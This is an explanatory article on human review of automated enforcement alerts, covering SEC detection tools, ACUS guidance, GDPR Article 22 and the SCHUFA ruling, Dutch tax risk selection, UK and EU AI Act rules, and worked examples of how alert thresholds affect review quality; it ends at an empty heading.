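# Human review of automated alerts in regulatory enforcement: discretion, overrides and evidence

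## How does an automated alert become an enforcement action?

*Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), defines regulatory enforcement as detecting, investigating and prosecuting potential violations of the laws that a government agency administers. ACUS is a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. Tax authorities, securities regulators and environmental inspectorates all do this work, and they oversee more people, firms and sites than their staff can look at.

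Many agencies use software to search their records and pick out cases. The software produces an alert, or flag, which is an automated signal that a case may involve a violation. An official then drops the case or escalates it, which means moving it to a more serious stage, such as an inspection, an investigation, a report to another authority or a sanction. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2019) looked for uses of artificial intelligence (AI) at some 170 American federal agencies and found more in enforcement than in any other function.

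### Kinds of alert

The simplest alerts come from fixed rules written by people. For example, a rule might flag every tax return that lists lower wages than the employer reported. An official can check such an alert in a minute. Risk scores are harder to check. They come from a statistical model that uses past cases to find which features were associated with violations, then gives each new case a number or a band such as "high".

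Anomaly detection does not need records of past violations. The software models ordinary behaviour and flags departures from it, and an official then has to find out whether the flagged behaviour is unlawful. Some agencies instead receive a list of every case ranked by estimated risk, where a firm's position depends partly on which other firms are listed. They work down the list until they have no inspectors left to assign.

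### One tax return, from data to appeal

In an invented example, a self-employed caterer files a tax return with $90,000 of sales and $70,000 of costs. The tax authority's software combines the return with reports from card processors, her earlier returns and the results of past audits, and a model uses this data to calculate a score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score has no effect by itself. Managers have to choose a threshold, and their choice depends largely on staff numbers. If a million people file and examiners can look at 10,000 returns, managers set the threshold so that 10,000 returns score above it.

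Suppose that 4,000 of those 10,000 filers understated their tax, and that 40,000 of the whole million did. The precision of the alerts, the share of flagged cases that are violations, is then 40%. Their recall, the share of violations that the software flags, is 10%. A lower threshold would catch more of the 36,000 violations the software missed, but would usually also add honest filers to the 6,000 already in the queue.

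The caterer's return goes to a reviewer, the official who first examines an alert. The reviewer may notice that she bought a van that year, which explains the costs, and close the case. Otherwise the case goes to a supervisor, who can approve, reverse or stop an escalation. Job titles differ between tax authorities, and some authorities merge two of the steps, but a typical sequence is as follows.

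| Stage | Who can stop the case | What the caterer has already borne |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Staff who correct records, if anyone spots an error | Nothing she can see, though a wrong entry may already count against her |
| Score | Nobody looks at her case; designers chose what the model counts | Nothing she can see |
| Threshold | Managers, for thousands of filers at once | Nothing she can see |
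| Alert | Staff who filter out duplicates and trivial sums | Perhaps a delayed refund |
| Reviewer | The reviewer, by closing the alert | Perhaps a longer delay |
| Supervisor | The supervisor, by refusing to open an audit | The same |
| Audit | The examiner or supervisor, by closing it without changes | Days of searching for receipts, an accountant's fee, worry |
| Penalty | The official who must approve it | All of that, and a demand for money |
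| Appeal | An appeals officer or a court | Legal fees and a long wait, which a win may not make good |

A mistaken alert does little harm to the person it flags until the audit opens, but she cannot object before then because she does not know about the alert. By the time she can object, the audit is already a burden to her. Only officials can stop a mistaken case before that happens, which is why the few minutes a reviewer spends on the alert matter.

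### Selecting a case and deciding it

An alert selects a case for scrutiny. A separate decision, based on evidence from the audit, determines whether the firm broke the law and what it owes. Agencies can fairly say that selecting a case punishes nobody, but Engstrom and Ho argue that a regulatory action is costly to defend against even for a firm that wins. They borrow a phrase from studies of criminal courts, that the process can be the punishment. The US Supreme Court acknowledged such burdens in *Marshall v. Jerrico* in 1980, but according to Engstrom and Ho it has not treated them as a harm with a legal remedy. A wrongly selected firm may therefore be able to complain only to the agency.

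Reviewers and supervisors have discretion to the extent that law and working practice let them choose whether to act on a case. They override the software when they decide against its recommendation. A downward override dismisses a flagged case, and an upward override escalates a case that the software left unflagged or scored low. Upward overrides take more initiative, because a return with a score of 0.2 reaches a reviewer only if someone looks for it or a tip comes in.

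An override is corrective if the algorithm's recommendation was wrong, and mistaken if the recommendation was right. Officials may be able to make corrective overrides when they have private information, meaning relevant knowledge that the algorithm lacks, such as knowledge about the caterer's van. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence indicates it is wrong, makes corrective overrides less likely. In this reference, human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. The law has its own tests for meaningful review.

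### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has some of the best-documented tools. Engstrom and Ho interviewed the staff who built them. Two of the tools look for insider trading, which is trading on important information that the public does not yet have. Several people handle a case before either tool runs.

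The search usually starts with a company whose share price has moved sharply. Analysts collect the notices that companies must file about major events. One program sorts these notices by type of event, such as a takeover or a drug approval. Another, trained on past notices that led to closer review, flags those that may deserve investigation. Analysts also look at how heavily people traded the stock beforehand. An examiner who finds the trading suspicious issues a "bluesheet request", which requires brokers to hand over detailed records of who traded the stock, going back up to three years.

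The anomaly detectors run only at this point. ARTEMIS looks for repeat offenders by comparing the new records with those from every earlier request. ATLAS looks for first-time offenders. Its developers fit the model to traders who lost money and apply it to those who made money, assuming that honest winners trade much as losers do. Winners who trade very differently therefore appear anomalous. Both tools then calculate Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to show investigators which features made a trader look unusual.

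A third tool deals with investment advisers, of whom the SEC oversaw more than 13,200 at the time. It reads their disclosure forms and sorts the advisers into high, medium and low risk, based on patterns in earlier forms from advisers whom SEC staff had referred for enforcement. An official receives each high-risk rating, along with the weight of each feature in the score. Tax officials in the United States audit some returns at random, which gives them a fair sample of who cheats. The SEC has no equivalent, which weakens its training data. Engstrom and Ho feared that the SEC's models would partly reproduce the habits of overworked enforcers instead of finding new kinds of misconduct.

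In 2019 SEC enforcement staff could use these tools or ignore them, and many were sceptical. The technologists told Engstrom and Ho that staff were often unmoved by a bare "high risk" label on an adviser with dozens of pages of disclosures. Staff wanted to know which passage had triggered the label and why, so the developers added explanations and made the interfaces easier to use. This account comes from the people who had to persuade staff to use the tools, and nobody counted how many flags staff dismissed, but it suggests that staff demanded reasons before they would act. Engstrom and Ho did not expect this to last of its own accord, because the SEC could make the tools compulsory and staff might gradually rely less on their own judgement.

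ARTEMIS was still in use in January 2026, when Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* (2026) listed it among the SEC's surveillance programs. The SEC had set up an AI task force in August 2025. In a March 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, Atkins (2026) said the task force's work includes tools to choose firms for examination, detect misconduct and review disclosures. Speaking for himself and not the Commission, he called human involvement imperative at every stage of the risk assessment program and said that algorithmic detection cannot be "the sole basis of an SEC enforcement action". This limit is modest, because any case in which a lawyer has read the file and gathered some further evidence would satisfy it, however large a part the anomaly score played in opening the file.

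### Inspections, and alerts inside firms

*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), the report ACUS commissioned before adopting its recommendation, describes another SEC tool, the Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment, which uses historical data to identify company filings that suggest misconduct. It also describes a trial at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in which the agency's compliance office and the University of Chicago built a model to choose which facilities to inspect under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste. According to the EPA's own inventory of AI uses, the model improved detection of violations by 47%.

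The 47% figure is hard to use without a baseline. An improvement of that size would raise the number of sites where inspectors find violations from 20 in every 100 to about 29, or from 40 to about 59. The figure also does not separate the model's contribution from what inspectors did with its suggestions, so it is evidence about targeting, not about human review.

The alerts in these examples all arise inside the agency, but many others arise inside the firms an agency regulates. A bank that must report suspicious transactions runs its own monitoring software. A bank employee reviews the alerts first and decides which to escalate, influenced by the bank's own worries about missing something. The agency's analysts start from the reports the bank decides to send, and normally don't see the alerts that the employee closed.

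### Why enforcers may decline to act

Agencies had discretion over enforcement long before they had software. The traditional argument for it, as Engstrom and Ho set it out, starts from the fact that budgets are finite, possible targets are nearly limitless, and searching for violators can itself use up the budget. An agency can deter violations without pursuing everyone it could. Even a case whose benefits exceed its costs may be the wrong one to bring if the same staff could do more good elsewhere. For example, an inspector is right to let a late form go in order to spend the day at a leaking storage tank.

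The same discretion can hide the fact that an agency has stopped enforcing a statute it dislikes or is choosing its targets arbitrarily. Where firms compete, an action against one benefits its rivals. Engstrom and Ho thought algorithms could make such problems either easier or harder to detect. A single written set of criteria is easier to check for consistency than the habits of many officials, unless the model is so complex that nobody can tell what its criteria are.

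A risk score estimates how likely a violation is, not whether it is worth pursuing. A reviewer who dismisses a correct alert about a trivial breach may therefore not have made a mistake, although a study that compares dismissals with later findings of violations would count the dismissal as one. Karanicolas argues that AI systems tend to handle cases badly when an enforcement decision could reasonably go either way, and that agencies most need people with expertise for these cases.

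Discretion can change how many cases an agency brings, as recent figures from the SEC illustrate. Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson (2026), in *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory*, report between 583 and 862 enforcement actions a year from fiscal 2018 to 2024, then 456 in fiscal 2025, and estimate 153 for the first nine months of fiscal 2026. The drop is partly due to a government shutdown, and the 2026 figure excludes September, usually the busiest month, but they also find that the commission has become more selective about the cases it authorises. The agency was expanding its use of AI at the same time, so more detection software need not lead to more cases. Huffman and colleagues add that investigations that close without a case still take up firms' time and effort.

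### What ACUS recommends, and what has changed

Karanicolas argued that the usual safeguard, putting a "human in the loop", is unsatisfactory because people tend to defer to automated recommendations and because many enforcement choices have no single right answer to check the machine against. Review thorough enough to matter might take as many hours as doing the work by hand, which would eliminate the promised savings. He suggested that, for some highly sensitive roles, agencies consider allowing AI only as a research tool for staff. He also wanted agencies to consider how much a system influences the final decision, instead of asking only whether a person reviews it.

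ACUS Recommendation 2024-5, adopted in December 2024, is milder. Under it, agencies should consider whether and how far a tool will shift decision-making authority to automated systems. Staff who rely on a tool's output should be trained on its capabilities, risks and limits, and should understand how to assess the output before relying on it. ACUS also asks agencies, consistent with existing law, to tell people when a tool provided a meaningful basis for an action against them, and to give them a way to complain. But the recommendation sets no test of adequate review, so an agency could follow all of it and still give reviewers two minutes per alert, or never find out how often they disagree with the software.

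Part of the policy behind the ACUS recommendation is no longer in force. The recommendation drew on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and on M-24-10, the Office of Management and Budget memorandum that implemented it. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed the budget office to revise that memorandum, according to *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin. In April the office's director replaced the memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Kazia Nowacki, ACUS's deputy research director, noted the change in *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*, published in The Regulatory Review, and still advised agencies to follow the recommendation.

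The new memorandum keeps more of the old one than its title suggests. It covers independent regulators such as the SEC and attaches duties to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they test such systems, train the operators, and offer the people affected a timely human review and appeal where appropriate. Much enforcement software may still fall outside these duties. Alerts from purely human-written rules do not meet the memorandum's definition of AI. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact does not name tax audits or securities examinations, and an agency can argue that a score used only to select a case is not a principal basis for any such decision. Where the duties do apply, agencies must provide human oversight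 "suitable for high-impact use cases", but the memorandum leaves them to decide what is suitable.

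## When does the law treat human review as meaningful?

The American memorandum lets agencies decide what human oversight is suitable. European agencies have a stronger reason to get this right, because European data protection law bans some decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Most of the legal argument about meaningful review concerns that ban, and since 2024 much of it has been about Dutch tax returns.

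### The ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's behaviour or reliability. The EU Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so an agency can breach it even if nobody objects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. The regulation's preamble mentions detecting tax fraud as a purpose for such a law. A separate EU directive contains a similar ban for police and prosecutors.

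The GDPR protects individuals but not companies. The self-employed caterer in the earlier example could therefore rely on Article 22, but a restaurant chain could not, even if an inspector gave little thought to the score that selected it.

Because the ban covers only *solely* automated decisions, an agency can stay outside it by involving a person. The EU's data protection regulators tried to stop agencies from avoiding the ban with an employee who approves whatever the software produces. Their joint guidelines ask for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Two Dutch junior ministers summarised the guidelines in written answers to an MP, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2025). They wrote that the reviewer must also take all relevant data into account, and that the review must be more than a symbolic act. A tax official who sees only a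 name, a score and an "approve" button would not meet the data requirement, even if she had the authority to reject the flag.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, predicts whether someone will repay a loan and supplies the score to banks, where an employee makes the final decision on the application. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

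Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, identifies three conditions in the Court of Justice's reasoning, all of which must hold. First, there must be a decision, which the Court reads broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score met this condition because the bank employee became involved only after SCHUFA had calculated it. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court that referred the case had said that the score mainly determined what the bank did, and that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice relied on that description and did not examine how bank staff handled applications.

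The court also explained why a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could not demand that SCHUFA explain its automated logic, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank could not explain it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Under the ruling, the legal status of a score depends on what people do with it. If reviewers sent nearly all of the 10,000 flagged returns in the earlier example to audit, a court could find that the software had in effect decided who was audited, whatever the reviewers' formal powers. That would be much harder to argue if they closed half. The Court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether the review was careful, since both careful and careless reviewers would agree with a very accurate system almost every time. To tell the difference,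 an outsider would need to know what the reviewers looked at and what might have changed their minds.

Article 22 applies only if an audit also counts as a significant effect. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this condition in April 2023, in cases about automated decisions by the taxi platforms Uber and Ola. According to *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), an opinion by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), some of the decisions repeatedly affected how much work drivers got, and so their income. Others involved serious accusations, and the possibility that these would lead to a report to the regulator or the loss of a taxi licence was enough to count as a significant effect. The accusations are the closest parallel to an enforcement alert, since they too could prompt an authority to act.

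### The Dutch dispute over tax flags

The Dutch tax administration checks every income tax return against a set of selection rules. A rule might select first-time homeowners, on the assumption that they often make mistakes. If a return matches none of the rules, it goes through a "green lane", where the software issues the assessment without anyone looking at the return. If it matches one, it leaves the automated process and an employee may examine it.

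Dutch law lets public bodies automate routine decisions, but not decisions based on profiling. After the SCHUFA proceedings raised doubts about the selection rules, the finance ministry consulted the government's lawyers, Pels Rijcken. They concluded in March 2024 that an automated selection for extra checks was probably itself a decision of the kind Article 22 bans. No sector had a specific law authorising such selection, so this reading would have made every form of risk profiling by Dutch public bodies unlawful, according to Çapkurt. The ministry then consulted the data protection authority.

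The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens agreed with more of this than its conclusion suggests. It accepted that many of the selection rules involve profiling, and that selecting a return, or not selecting it, is a "decision" within the meaning of Article 22. A rule that selects returns above a certain amount is profiling if the reason is that errors are common there, but not if the reason is that a different tax rate applies. People the software labels low-risk have been profiled too.

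The authority disagreed with Pels Rijcken about the effects of selection for a manual check. Selection does not change anyone's legal position, and the authority thought that the extra time, effort and questions would not normally affect a taxpayer significantly. It took the same view of a full examination of a sole trader's books. A higher chance that officials will find a real error does not count as a significant effect either, because anyone who files a return can expect checks. This view is nearly the opposite of Engstrom and Ho's argument that the process itself can be the punishment.

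The authority recognised exceptions. An unannounced home visit triggered only by the software could be a significant effect, as could a risk label that the agency shares with other authorities, or a flag that leads to another full check year after year. If the software alone produces effects like these, the agency needs a specific law.

Otherwise, public bodies may use automated risk selection without one if they meet five conditions. They must investigate and counter the risk of discrimination beforehand, and check periodically for discrimination afterwards. Consequences for the person may follow only after meaningful human intervention. The selection must not automatically have other significant effects. The person must be able to find out about the selection no later than when the agency announces its final decision.

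To intervene meaningfully, an official must know how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision, and must check whether the assumption behind the flag holds in the case at hand. In the caterer's case, this would mean knowing that the software had flagged her high costs and finding out whether the van explained them. The authority does not regard a review as meaningful if the official does not know how the rule works. It also says that an agency may not use a rule at all if nobody can properly check its criteria, such as the weights in a neural network, because the person affected could not effectively challenge it in court. Taken literally, this could exclude many of the machine-learned risk scores that enforcers elsewhere rely on.

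### What the critics say

Çapkurt argues that the five conditions combine different kinds of requirements. Testing for discrimination and informing people are duties under the GDPR, but they do not determine whether a decision was solely automated, because an agency could test its software thoroughly and still decide every case on the score alone.

Çapkurt's objection to the authority's account of human intervention matters more for reviewers. The authority stresses what the official knows about the algorithm, while the test in SCHUFA is how far the score determines what the official does. Suppose one official knows the selection rule by heart and opens an investigation for every flag, while another has never seen the rule but reads each file from the beginning and closes a third of them. On Çapkurt's reading, the first official is the problem. The authority's opinion counts against the second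 and is unclear about the first. In one passage, the authority describes a selection as fully automated if both the computer in fact decides and the official does not know how the rule works. In another, the official's ignorance of the rule is enough.

Çapkurt's reading fits SCHUFA better, but the authority's reading makes practical sense, because an official who does not know why the software flagged a return cannot easily tell whether the reason is good.

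A model that the Dutch benefits agency used until July 2020 illustrates both concerns. It scored applications for childcare and rent benefits, and a special team examined those with high scores. Team members knew that an application was high-risk but not why, so they had too little information to correct the model. The score could also bias their review. Some told the accountants PwC, who investigated in 2023, that they followed their instructions to request evidence and may have searched extra carefully for something that would confirm the score.

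The agency also used the scores when it nominated 561 suspicious addresses for joint investigations with other bodies. For 56 of them, the score was the only reason. But PwC could not reconstruct what most of the scores had led to, because the agency's records were too poor. Çapkurt concludes that nobody can now establish how often, if ever, the agency broke Article 22.

Çapkurt contrasts this with Amsterdam's Smart Check, which the city tested on welfare applications between April and August 2023. The algorithm assessed 1,582 applications and marked 408 as worth investigating. Staff then answered six questions about each marked case, including whether the three most important data points clearly indicated a problem, and decided whether to pass it to an enforcement specialist. Çapkurt thinks Article 22 probably did not apply, because staff had room to judge. She infers this from the design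 of the procedure. The number of flags staff rejected would be better evidence of influence, but she does not give it. The city dropped the algorithm after the trial because it could not rule out bias, although the algorithm had selected cases more effectively than the manual process.

Critics also dispute the authority's view that a manual check rarely affects a person significantly. Çapkurt accepts that applicants must expect officials to check facts, but says a profiling algorithm should not determine on its own whom they check. The legal scholars Zwenne, Van der Voorn and Zamani make a similar argument, described by Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*. The three scholars see merit in both positions, but find more support in the case law for treating the selection itself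 as an automated decision, which Article 22 bans if it affects the person significantly.

The authority replied that it had written its opinion about a concrete tax procedure, not as a commentary on SCHUFA, and had never meant to limit itself to Article 22. This answers the complaint about the five conditions fairly well but does not settle whether knowledge or influence makes a review meaningful.

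### Privacy law as a separate hurdle

Even a thorough review may not make a selection lawful. Çapkurt points out that profiling interferes with private life, which the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protect, so an agency needs a sufficiently precise legal basis for profiling. In 2017 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against tax inspectors who had compared drivers' mileage records with police photographs of number plates. The inspectors deleted the non-matches and used the rest to decide whom to investigate by hand, but this manual work did not make up for the missing legal basis. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system that profiled people for fraud risk, partly because the workings of the risk model were not disclosed.

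A claim based on a fundamental right also offers people a better remedy than one under the GDPR. Dutch courts usually exclude evidence that an agency obtained by violating a fundamental right, but they do not automatically exclude it for a breach of the GDPR. A taxpayer might therefore prove under the GDPR that the review of her flag was a formality and still have to pay the tax the audit uncovered.

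In July 2025 the ministers told the Tweede Kamer that they saw no conflict between the authority's opinion and SCHUFA. As far as they knew, public bodies used risk selection only to decide whether to act, and any consequences came after human review. They acknowledged that the meaning of "meaningful" was still unsettled, and agreed with the MP that nobody could establish the role of a risk score without documentation and openness. But they declined to compile the government-wide inventory of profiling tools that parliament had requested, arguing that tools that meet the authority's conditions fall outside the ban. Çapkurt had already called this reasoning very strange, because nobody can say that a tool falls outside the ban without first finding out how it influences officials.

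### Review in Dutch agencies

The tax administration's answers to the regulator gave reason for doubt. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter from August of that year, describes them. The tax administration was using more than 100 selection tools. For over half of them, the justification for the selection criteria rested on general experience or was undocumented. Some tools involved no human intervention, and for others the tax administration did not know whether there was any.

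Article 22 does not require human intervention for selections without significant effects, so its absence is not always unlawful. But an agency that does not know whether anyone reviews a tool's output can hardly show that the review is meaningful. The authority asked for a plan, due by 1 December 2025, to test the tools against most of its conditions and to consider whether some tools needed a specific law after all. It intended to respond in early 2026.

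Drouen and colleagues conducted a broader study for a network of public service bodies, with funding from the interior ministry. They sent a questionnaire to 86 organisations and received 36 complete responses. Of the 50 organisations that answered at least the basic question, 22% used automated risk selection and another 10% did not know whether they did. The researchers also held group interviews with staff from eleven bodies.

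Almost all of the eleven organisations regarded human intervention as a given, but they meant different things by it. Some gave reviewers the decision tree behind a selection. One admitted that its reviewers got no explanation of what the system had done, and that this fell just short of the authority's standard. Others deliberately withheld the information so that reviewers would approach the file without prejudice. One organisation hid the scores and mixed randomly chosen people with those the algorithm had selected, so an adviser could not tell whether the algorithm had selected a client.

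That last practice shows that the authority's test can be awkward. Reviewers who don't know that a case was flagged cannot defer to the flag, which addresses the concern about influence very well, but they also cannot check the assumption behind the flag.

Two organisations had tried to give their staff a more substantial role. One let staff use their own judgement instead of following a fixed series of steps, and the other began hiring people with a higher level of education for the decision-making posts. Many of the bodies saw little connection between the risk selection and the outcome, because many steps came in between. An inspector might read the file, visit the site and find a violation before anyone imposed a fine. None of these bodies' decisions mentioned that risk selection had played a part, although the authority's opinion requires agencies to disclose this.

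Drouen and colleagues concluded that Article 22's ban did not seem to apply to the tools these bodies described. This is weak evidence of compliance, as they warn, because they did not watch the tools in use and several organisations were still compiling a list of their tools.

### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, UK law has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The general rules are in Article 22A of the UK GDPR, and a parallel version in the *Data Protection Act 2018* covers law-enforcement processing (the use of personal data to deal with crime).

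Neither version lists what a reviewer must know or do. Under the law-enforcement version, anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. This is closer to the test of influence in SCHUFA than to the Dutch authority's concern with knowledge. But the Act does not specify how much profiling is too much. A minister can decide whether review counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case by issuing regulations, which need Parliament's approval but not a new Act.

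The law-enforcement version also changes the rules for decisions made without meaningful review. Automated decisions that rely on sensitive data remain banned, unless the person explicitly consents or the law requires or authorises them. The police and similar bodies may take other significant decisions automatically, but they must inform the person, let her respond, give her access to human intervention and allow her to contest the decision. Under this version, a decision is significant only if its effect is *adverse*, whereas the Amsterdam rulings extend the European protection to favourable decisions as well.

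An agency can skip those safeguards where they would, for example, obstruct an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For a suspect who doesn't know about the automated decision, this review after the fact may be the only check. The Dutch authority, by contrast, wants the official to step in before the person is significantly affected.

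The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the general rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation on 31 March. It was still a draft in June, so agencies have had to apply the new test for months without final guidance. The draft covers what makes a decision solely automated and what human intervention means, and the ICO plans to use it in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. It does not cover law-enforcement processing, for which the ICO has a separate guide. The Act also leaves open the Dutch question of whether selecting someone for an audit is a significant decision, although ministers could resolve that by regulation too.

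### The AI Act and the American memorandum

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the system's capabilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a watchlist, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check in policing and border control where it would be disproportionate.

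Article 14 is mostly about what overseers are able to do. A system can comply with it even if the reviewer never overrides a score, as long as the system lets her do so. Under SCHUFA, however, the fact that she never overrides a score could be strong evidence against the agency. Buying a compliant system therefore does not show that an agency's reviews are meaningful under the GDPR.

The article may also exclude much of the software that enforcers use. It applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk AI, and most of the organisations that Drouen and colleagues asked said their selection tools were not part of an AI system and were usually simple decision trees. Agencies also do not have to comply yet. The EU has postponed the first duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National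 Law Review.

The American budget office's memorandum is vaguer about oversight than any of these rules, but it avoids one of the GDPR's weaknesses. An agency can take a decision out of Article 22's ban by adding a human reviewer, which gives it a reason to describe its review as meaningful and little reason to check whether it is. Under the memorandum, adding a reviewer does not release the agency from its duties.

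None of the rules compared here sets a minimum review time per case or requires agencies to record how often reviewers disagree with the software. Under SCHUFA, that record could be an agency's most useful evidence. In the table, "timing" means when the person must be involved.

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Information | Timing | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the EU guidelines | Able to change the decision | Required, but with no set standard | All relevant data | Before the decision takes effect; afterwards on request if a law permits automation | Impact assessment in almost all cases |
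| Dutch authority's opinion | Able to prevent or change the consequences | Knows how the selection rule works and how it shapes the outcome | Whether the assumption behind the flag holds in this case | After selection, before any significant effect | Impact assessment; final decision discloses the risk selection |
| UK law-enforcement rules | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, but the extent of profiling counts in judging the review | While taking the decision, or soon afterwards if an exemption applies | Person receives information about automated decisions, unless an exemption applies |
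| AI Act Article 14 (from December 2027) | Able to disregard, override and stop the system | Understands its limits and is aware of automation bias | Enough to understand and monitor the system | While the system is in use; before action on a biometric match | No log of overrides |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" | Trained operators | Left to the agency | During use; timely review and appeal afterwards where appropriate | Agency documents its compliance |

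## What does a reviewer need in order to judge an alert?

Legal tests of meaningful review focus on what the reviewer knows and what she is allowed to change. They leave out how rare violations are, although this largely determines how many of the alerts she sees are wrong.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose that 100,000 people file tax returns and 1,000 of them understate their tax. The tax authority's software has a recall of 80%, so it flags 800 of those 1,000. It also has a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest returns. The reviewers therefore receive 5,750 flags, of which only 800, or 13.9%, are right.

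Reviewers can improve on this a great deal without being especially accurate. Suppose they escalate 90% of the real violations they see and dismiss 80% of the mistaken flags. The table compares them with reviewers who approve everything and reviewers who escalate the same number of cases but pick them at random.

| What the reviewers do | Cases escalated | Violators | Honest filers | Precision | Overall recall |
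|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every flag | 5,750 | 800 | 4,950 | 13.9% | 80% |
| Judge each case, with the accuracy above | 1,710 | 720 | 990 | 42.1% | 72% |
| Pick 1,710 flags at random | 1,710 | 238 | 1,472 | 13.9% | 24% |

The reviewers who judge each case spare 3,960 honest filers an audit but let 80 violators go. More than half of the people they escalate are honest, so the auditors still have to separate honest filers from violators. These reviewers also can't recover the 200 violators whom the software never flagged. Reviewers who pick at random dismiss just as many flags but catch only a third as many violators.

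The reviewers' contribution is easier to see if we do the same calculation in odds. Before the software runs, there is 1 violator for every 99 honest filers. A violator is 16 times as likely as an honest filer to trigger a flag (80% against 5%), so the odds among flagged returns are 16 to 99. The reviewers are 4.5 times as likely to escalate a flagged violator as a flagged honest filer (90% against 20%), so the odds among escalated returns are 72 to 99. This is equivalent to the 42.1% probability in the table.

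The factor of 4.5 has to come from evidence not already in the score, such as the receipt for the van. If a reviewer finds the high costs suspicious for the same reason that they raised the caterer's score, she has counted one fact twice and her factor is close to 1.

### How the threshold sets the quality of review

Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alerts have 3,600 minutes a day between them. At 5 minutes a case, they clear the 5,750 flags in 8 working days. At 30 minutes a case, they need 48 working days, or almost ten weeks. If the software produces a new batch of this size every 20 working days, they have 12.5 minutes for each case, even if they are instructed to review carefully.

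Now suppose managers lower the threshold to catch more violators, which raises recall to 90% but doubles the false-positive rate to 10%. The software now flags 10,800 returns, and reviewers have less than 7 minutes for each. Reviewing faster could easily cancel the gain. If it cuts the share of real violations that reviewers recognise from 90% to below 80%, they will escalate fewer violators than the original 720, even though the software has flagged 100 more.

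The managers who choose the threshold therefore also decide how thorough the review can be. They could instead set the threshold based on how much time a case needs. At 30 minutes each, ten reviewers can handle 2,400 flags in 20 days, so the managers would raise the threshold until the software produced no more than that. The software would miss more violators, but reviewers would have time to read the files it flagged.

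A threshold that suits one year can be wrong for the next. Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, measured the loss this causes, using 46,564 Bitcoin transactions labelled licit or illicit and divided into 49 time steps. They trained a simple statistical model on ten consecutive steps, chose the threshold that would have worked best in that period, and applied both to the next step. They then moved forward through the data and repeated the process.

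To compare thresholds, they added up two kinds of loss:

loss = (missed illicit transactions × cost of a miss) + (mistaken flags × cost of a mistaken flag)

They assumed that a miss is either 10 or 25 times as bad as a mistaken flag. They compared the inherited threshold with the one that would have been best for the new step, which nobody could have known in advance. The inherited threshold often led to about twice the loss, and sometimes more.

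According to Bhatt and Sharma, the main cause was the threshold, not a decline in the model's accuracy. The illicit share of transactions had fallen from 14.3% in the early periods to 5.3% in the later ones. If missing an illicit transaction is ten times as bad as flagging a legitimate one, a transaction is worth flagging when its chance of being illicit is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. But a model trained on the early periods overstates the risk in the later ones. If only the illicit share has changed, a transaction that the old model scores at 9% has about a 3% chance of being illicit, so flagging it wastes an investigator's time.

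Part of the gap is unavoidable because the benchmark used hindsight. The study also treats every flag as an enforcement action, with no reviewer in between. Reviewers might reduce the damage if they noticed the change, but it could also mislead them. At the recall and false-positive rate of the tax example, the same fall in violations would cut precision from 73% to 47%. Reviewers who had learned to expect about three in four flags to be right would now face flags that were wrong more than half the time.

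### Reasons for the flag

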